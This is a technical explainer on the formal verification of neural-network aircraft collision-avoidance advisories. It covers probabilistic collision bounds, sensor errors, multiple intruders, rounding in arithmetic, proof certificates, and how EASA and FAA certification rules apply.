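Wider limits on the intruder can't solve this problem completely. Suppose both aircraft start level at the same altitude, and the intruder copies every climb and descent of the ownship $d$ seconds later. If $y(t)$ is the ownship's altitude and $v_{max}$ its greatest vertical rate, the vertical gap is

$$|y(t) - y(t-d)| \le v_{max}\, d$$

The strongest advisory calls for 2,500 ft/min, and at that rate, with a one-second delay, the gap never exceeds 42 ft. The delay would have to exceed 2.4 seconds for the ownship to gain 100 ft of separation. Climb and descend advisories don't change the horizontal paths, so if those paths bring the aircraft within 500 ft of each other, an NMAC occurs whatever the network advises. The same holds for turns if the intruder is faster and can turn at least as tightly.

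Every worst-case proof must therefore assume that the intruder is less agile than the ownship. The game proofs of Cleaveland and her co-authors require this explicitly, and Julian and Kochenderfer's turn proof failed when both aircraft had the same speed. A proof can't establish whether real intruders stay within this limit, because that depends on the traffic.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

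An intruder that copies the ownship is possible but extremely unlikely. A yes-or-no analysis ignores the difference, and as its limits on acceleration become more realistic, it will eventually find some sequence of manoeuvres that ends in an NMAC. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore computed an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.)

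They used VerticalCAS networks with five layers of 25 units, and replaced the limits on acceleration with a probability for each one:

| Aircraft | Acceleration | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Up at $g/8$, none, down at $g/8$ | One third each |
| Ownship after "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" | Up at $g/3$ | 0.5 |
| | Up at $g/2$ | 0.3 |
| | Down at $g/3$, against the advisory | 0.2 |

The ownship follows the advisory from the previous second, which represents a short reaction time.

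As in the forward analysis, the program divides the states into cells and uses ReluVal to list the advisories $A_c$ that the network can issue anywhere in cell $c$. For advisory $a$ and acceleration outcome $i$, which has probability $p_i$, it finds the set $C_i(a)$ of cells that the aircraft could reach a second later. Cells inside the NMAC zone get a probability of 1. The bound for every other cell is

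$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \; \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(a)} P(c')$$

Suppose the network can advise either a climb or a descent in a cell, and the three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a climb, the worst reachable cells for those outcomes have bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30, so the weighted sum is 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.06 = 0.073. For a descent, the bounds are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.10, and the sum is 0.046. The cell's bound is the larger sum, 0.073, even if the network advises a climb in only a tiny part of the cell.

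Both maximisations push the bound up, so the size of the cells matters a great deal. The program starts with one huge cell and splits it wherever the network can issue more than one advisory. It first runs the network at the corners of a cell, and if they disagree, it splits the cell without calling the verifier. This took 11 minutes, against an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells. During the probability calculation, the program also splits any cell whose possible next cells have very different bounds. Katz and colleagues tested the effect with an intruder that starts each encounter, and remains, in a 90 ft/s descent:

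| Cells split where | Number of cells | Bound on NMAC probability 40 s before the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Several advisories are possible | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Also where next cells differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| Also where next cells differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also where the possible advisories differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

The first bound is useless, although the list of advisories used to compute it is already accurate. Nearly all the error comes from assuming that the aircraft always end up in the worst cell they can reach.

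For the full model, the bound is 0.0605 over all states 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Computing it took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst state, both aircraft are descending steeply and the intruder is about 660 ft below the ownship. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Simulations and a similar calculation for the table both gave lower probabilities, but neither is a guarantee. The analysis also exposed an error in the limits used to generate the policy, which the team might otherwise have missed.

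A limit of 6% is far too high to certify an aircraft system. But it applies to the worst starting state, while the rate of one NMAC in about 7,000 encounters from the earlier simulations is an average over many kinds of encounter, so the two aren't comparable. The 6% limit was also calculated for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way a fifth of the time.

The method replaces an assumption about limits with one about probabilities, which can also be wrong. The model draws each acceleration independently of the last, so the chance of moving against the advisory for five seconds in a row is $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000. A real pilot who misunderstands an advisory will probably misunderstand it for several seconds, which makes such sequences much more common than in the model.

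### The state estimate

The verifier receives the true state, but the aircraft's network receives an estimate. Suppose two level aircraft will lose horizontal separation in five seconds. The intruder is 60 ft above the ownship, but a faulty altitude report puts it 60 ft below. A climb at 1,500 ft/min is the right advisory for the reported state, but it raises the ownship by 86 ft, to within 26 ft of the intruder. A descent would have left a gap of 146 ft.

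Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for turns failed when they added position errors. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) developed a less pessimistic method in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They treat the sensors, estimator, controller and vehicle as one system whose only inputs are outside disturbances and the estimation error $e$. For each state $x$, they compute a value $V(x,t)$, the vehicle's smallest distance to failure between time $t$ and the end of the analysis under the worst errors and disturbances. If the value is positive, a vehicle in state $x$ at time $t$ stays safe until the analysis ends.

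The calculation runs backward in time and needs the most harmful error at each state. If the controller is simple enough to try every case, the result is exact, and for an unsafe system the calculation also gives the sequence of errors that causes the failure. For a neural network, a verifier bounds the outputs over all estimates $x + e$, and the calculation assumes the worst output within those bounds. The method stays sound but can raise false alarms. Lin and colleagues applied it to a rover and to an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera. They did not test it on collision advisories, but it would apply if a verifier listed every advisory possible for the estimates around each state.

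The method still needs a hard limit on the error. Lin and colleagues note that users can always choose a limit large enough to cover every error that occurs, though a larger limit causes more false alarms. But a sensor can lose an aircraft or confuse it with another, and a limit that covers those cases would make almost any advisory possible.

A proof about single runs of the network also doesn't carry over to ACAS X itself, which averages the scores over several possible states.

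### More than one intruder

Proofs that each cover one intruder don't combine into a proof for several, either. Suppose a level ownship will lose horizontal separation from two level intruders in five seconds, one 50 ft above it and one 50 ft below. It could avoid either intruder alone, since a 1,500 ft/min descent clears the upper one by 136 ft and a climb at the same rate clears the lower one by as much. But the climb passes within 36 ft of the upper intruder, the descent passes within 36 ft of the lower one, and level flight leaves both 50 ft away.

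Even where a good advisory exists, the system may choose one that no proof covers. Suppose the scores for climbing, staying level and descending are 10, 6 and 1 for one intruder and 1, 6 and 10 for another. The worst scores for the three advisories are then 1, 6 and 1. ACAS X picks the advisory whose worst score is highest, so it tells the ownship to stay level. Neither intruder alone would have produced that advisory, so a proof about the best-scoring advisory in each single-intruder encounter does not cover it.

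### The operating range

The research networks cover only part of the range in the ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu standards, as a comparison by Christensen and colleagues shows:

| Quantity | Research systems | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds in HorizontalCAS | One fixed value for each aircraft | 0 to 600 knots |
| Distance in HorizontalCAS | Up to 56,000 ft | About 85,000 ft for head-on encounters |
| Vertical rates in VerticalCAS | Up to 6,000 ft/min | Up to 10,000 ft/min |
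| Previous advisory | One label | Direction, strength, crossing and coordination |

A network still produces an advisory for a state outside the range its proof covers, with no warning that the proof doesn't apply. If the system rounds such a state to the nearest grid point, the error can be large. For example, it would treat an intruder descending at 8,000 ft/min as descending at 6,000 ft/min, so the predicted altitude would be off by 333 ft after ten seconds. The aircraft needs a separate check that detects such states and an approved fallback for them.

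### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers model the network as calculating with exact real numbers. The aircraft's computer stores a limited number of digits, so its results can differ slightly from the exact ones and can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. Researchers have constructed networks that pass verification but violate the verified property when run.

Even for a simple controller, a safety proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail to hold once outputs are rounded. In the earlier example, a car starts at position $p > 0$ and its controller outputs the velocity $-p/2$ for one second. The car is provably safe because its new position, $p - p/2$, is always positive. Suppose the controller instead stores its output in steps of 1/256 and rounds ties away from zero. At $p = 1/256$, the exact output is $-1/512$, which the controller rounds to $-1/256$. The car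 then reaches position zero, which violates the safety property.

The repair is to build a margin into the proof. If rounding changes the output by at most $\eta$, the condition for one second becomes

$$p + N(p) - \eta > 0 \quad\text{for every } p > 0$$

The controller $-p/2$ fails this for every positive $\eta$, because its margin shrinks to nothing near zero. The controller $-p/2 + 1/128$ passes because its margin is at least 1/128, four times the largest rounding error of 1/512. The proof then covers the controller in finite precision, for unlimited time. The game proofs for aircraft can be adapted in the same way, by letting the opponent that chooses the intruder's acceleration also add any error up to $\eta$ to each sensor reading and each command.

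For a network that picks the advisory with the best score, the required margin depends on the rounding error in its calculations. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of 50 products can be wrong by about three parts in a million of the sum of its terms' absolute values, and later layers can amplify the error. Rounding can't change the chosen advisory if the winning score leads by more than twice the bound on the error in the final scores. At the borders between advisories, no score has that lead, so a proof has to show that both advisories are safe there.

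The verifier also rounds its own calculations. If it always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, the computed range still contains the true one. In the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce from the 2025 competition, the PyRAT team states that its tool is sound in this sense. The description of α,β-CROWN, the winner, mentions only that it runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

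As noted earlier, enumeration avoids both problems if the system rounds its inputs to a grid and the check uses the aircraft's arithmetic.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample it reports by running the network on that input, but there is no equally simple way to check a proof.

The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this difference. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it. The organisers run the network on that input with standard software and ignore the output the tool reported. If the violation is real, the tools that reported a proof receive the penalty.

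This procedure catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Several independent tools give the same answers on all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries, which is good evidence that those answers are correct. When only one tool can solve a harder query, there is no such evidence for the proof it reports.

A *proof certificate* removes the need to trust the verifier. The verifier writes down its reasoning in a form that a much smaller program can check. For the small network from the explanation of verifiers, whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, a failure requires $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$. The certificate lists every case and the input limits that rule it out:

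| Case | A failure would need | Limits to add up | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ReLUs on | $2x_1 \ge 2.5$ | Twice $x_1 \le 1$ | $2 \ge 2.5$ |
| Only $h_1$ on | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 2.5$ | $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ | $2 \ge 2.5$ |
| Only $h_2$ on | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 2.5$ | $x_1 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 1$ | $2 \ge 2.5$ |
| Both off | $0 \ge 2.5$ | None | $0 \ge 2.5$ |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, multiplies and adds the listed inequalities, and verifies that the result is a contradiction. It needs no search and can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. Farkas' lemma, a theorem in linear programming, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case is impossible.

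The drawback of a certificate is its size. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for property 1 in 2017, and a certificate would need an entry for each case that remained. A certificate also can't help if the property is wrong, the aircraft runs a different network file, or its arithmetic differs from the real-number arithmetic in the proof.

### How large a network can be

Proofs over a whole operating range exist only for small networks with few inputs. These are the largest networks in the collision-avoidance work described so far:

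| Check over a range of encounters | ReLUs per network | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Cells, forward in time (Julian and Kochenderfer) | 125 | 3 |
| Control envelope (Teuber and colleagues) | 270 | 3 |
| Backward with rounded states (Bak and Tran) | 300 | 5 |
| Running every grid point (Christensen and colleagues) | 500 | 4 |
| Running every grid point (Jia and Rinard) | 700 | 5 |

The last two checks prove that a network agrees with a table or that its individual advisories have a given property, but they do not show that encounters stay free of near mid-air collisions (NMACs). They handle larger networks easily because they only run the networks.

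The number of inputs limits all five methods. The forward proof for HorizontalCAS took 227 CPU-hours at one pair of speeds. Covering ownship speeds of 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds of 0 to 1,200 ft/s in steps of 10 ft/s would require 13,200 pairs, or about 3 million CPU-hours at the same rate. A large computing centre could do this, but the extra speeds would also require bigger networks, which would make each query take longer.

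Proofs around single points extend to far larger networks. The 2025 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Its robustness queries typically test whether small changes to one given image can change the answer, which leaves most ReLUs fixed as on or off. A proof for one image does not carry over to other images. For larger networks, the NNV team also offers a statistical method, which it describes as giving only probabilistic guarantees.

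### Why the software rules fit badly

Regulators approve aircraft software mainly through DO-178C, a standard published by RTCA in the US and by EUROCAE in Europe as ED-12C. It requires developers to refine the aircraft's requirements step by step into detailed ones, trace every piece of code to a requirement, and test it. The rigour depends on how severe a failure would be, on a five-level scale from catastrophic to no effect on safety.

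Engineers can trace the code that multiplies a trained network's weights to its requirements, but they cannot say which requirement a particular weight serves. In July 2024, the US regulator, the FAA, concluded in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that existing guidance for software and complex hardware is not adequate for learned systems.

Test coverage under DO-178C, the share of the code that the tests exercise, is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a ReLU network has been tested. The network's code is a short loop of multiplications, additions and $\max(0,z)$, so a handful of tests can exercise all of it while leaving almost every on/off pattern of the ReLUs untested.

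Some developers have still made machine learning fit the existing process at the middle level of severity, for example to recognise runway signs. Christensen and colleagues report that the standard methods are insufficient above that level, and a wrong collision advisory can be catastrophic.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning applications. It extends the usual V-shaped process, in which developers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, to a *W-shaped* process with a middle part for the learned component. Developers manage the data, plan and run the training, and verify the trained model. They then convert it into the *inference model* that runs on the aircraft, and verify that version too.

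The concept paper attaches numbered objectives to these steps. Three of them matter most for the collision networks:

| Objective | What the developer must provide | What a formal check can contribute | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical bound on how the model performs on inputs outside its training data | A proof over the whole range, or a run at every grid point of a system that rounds its inputs | Whether the range and the rounding suit real flight |
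| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | Solver queries or a comparison with the table | Whether the requirements are complete |
| IMP-11 | Verification of the inference model against its requirements | A run in the aircraft's arithmetic, or a proof with a rounding margin | Whether the test setup matches the aircraft |

LM-04 is difficult to meet for most neural networks because the bounds from statistical theory are too loose to be useful. A proof in real-number arithmetic does not fully satisfy IMP-11 because it applies to the trained model, not the version that runs on board.

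EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in a joint 2023 project. According to EASA, formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for key certification objectives. The partners tested the methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, and identified scalability as the main obstacle.

Neither the objectives nor the project prescribes a tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives. A developer who wants to rely on a verifier must therefore persuade the regulator that the verifier is trustworthy. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) sets out a principle for AI-based tools that would also suit verifiers. A tool may not need qualification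 if someone independently checks all its output, but it does if a safety activity relies on unchecked output. If the verifier produces proof certificates, the developer could qualify the small program that checks them instead of the whole verifier.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

| Document | Body | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | EASA | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
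| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | Released on 3 June 2026, comments due by 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07, draft specifications | EASA | Proposed on 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | EUROCAE and SAE International | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| AI safety roadmap, Version I | FAA | Published in July 2024 as a plan |

Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. The new issue adds advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent, according to EASA's announcement (2026). This could matter for unmanned aircraft that follow turn advisories automatically. The new issue also covers other techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

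The concept papers are not binding. The draft specifications are the first step towards rules, and EASA presents them as its response to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March, that EASA had not published its responses by September, and that a second proposal was to follow.

ED-324 / ARP6983 is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Engineers from industry, regulators and universities have worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE invited public comments in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and slides from the same month on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft with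 a target of 31 December. The accompanying use-case document is due in mid-2027.

The FAA plans to start with low-risk applications and work up, agreeing on criteria with each applicant separately. It gives *learned* systems, which stay fixed in service, priority over *learning* systems, which keep changing. The collision networks are learned systems. They also fit one of the three applications the FAA's roadmap highlights, a network that replaces a calculation too slow to perform in flight. In 2024 the FAA suggested that common methods for critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It scheduled its first position papers on specific uses for early 2026 and set no date for formal advisory circulars.

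Under the roadmap, an applicant using a monitor must also explain why the backup system isn't the primary one if it can guarantee safe behaviour. For collision avoidance, the reason would be that a proved envelope prevents NMACs but doesn't account for nuisance alerts.

### The table as the specification

Most learned systems have no complete specification, because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible camera image, for example. The collision networks have the score table, and Christensen and colleagues build their case for certification on it:

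1. The table states the required advisory for every grid point, so it is a complete set of requirements.
2. The aircraft rounds each input to a grid point, so the network never receives any other input.
3. Developers run the network at every grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the network is wrong.
4. The combined system therefore meets every requirement, which satisfies LM-10 for the trained model and IMP-11 for the inference model.
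5. No unseen inputs remain, so the bound required by LM-04 is zero.

The proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into a bound predicted before testing and a bound confirmed afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that the full run over the grid satisfies the second part, but concede that the bounds from statistical theory are still too loose to satisfy the first.

Developers could go further and treat the network as a compressed data file. They would compare the decompressed advisories with the approved table entry by entry, as they would check any other copy of data, so it would not matter whether the network had learned anything.

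The second step is the most doubtful because sources disagree on whether ACAS Xu interpolates between grid points. If it does, the approved behaviour includes the advisories between the points, and a system that rounds its inputs doesn't reproduce them. The rounding is then a design change that needs its own safety evidence, and the bound of zero doesn't account for its effects.

The first step also leaves out the scores, which ACAS X needs to handle uncertain states and several intruders. A network trained only on the best advisory therefore meets the requirements of a simpler system.

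A regulator that has already accepted a table can reasonably accept an exact copy of it. But the copy repeats the table's unsafe advisories, such as those Jeannin and colleagues found in an early version. Simulation, flight tests and a safety assessment of the whole system are still needed to show that the advisories lead to safe flight.

The demonstration used the open-source tables. A developer would have to repeat it with the table in the standard and the flight computer's arithmetic before a regulator could consider the argument for a real aircraft.
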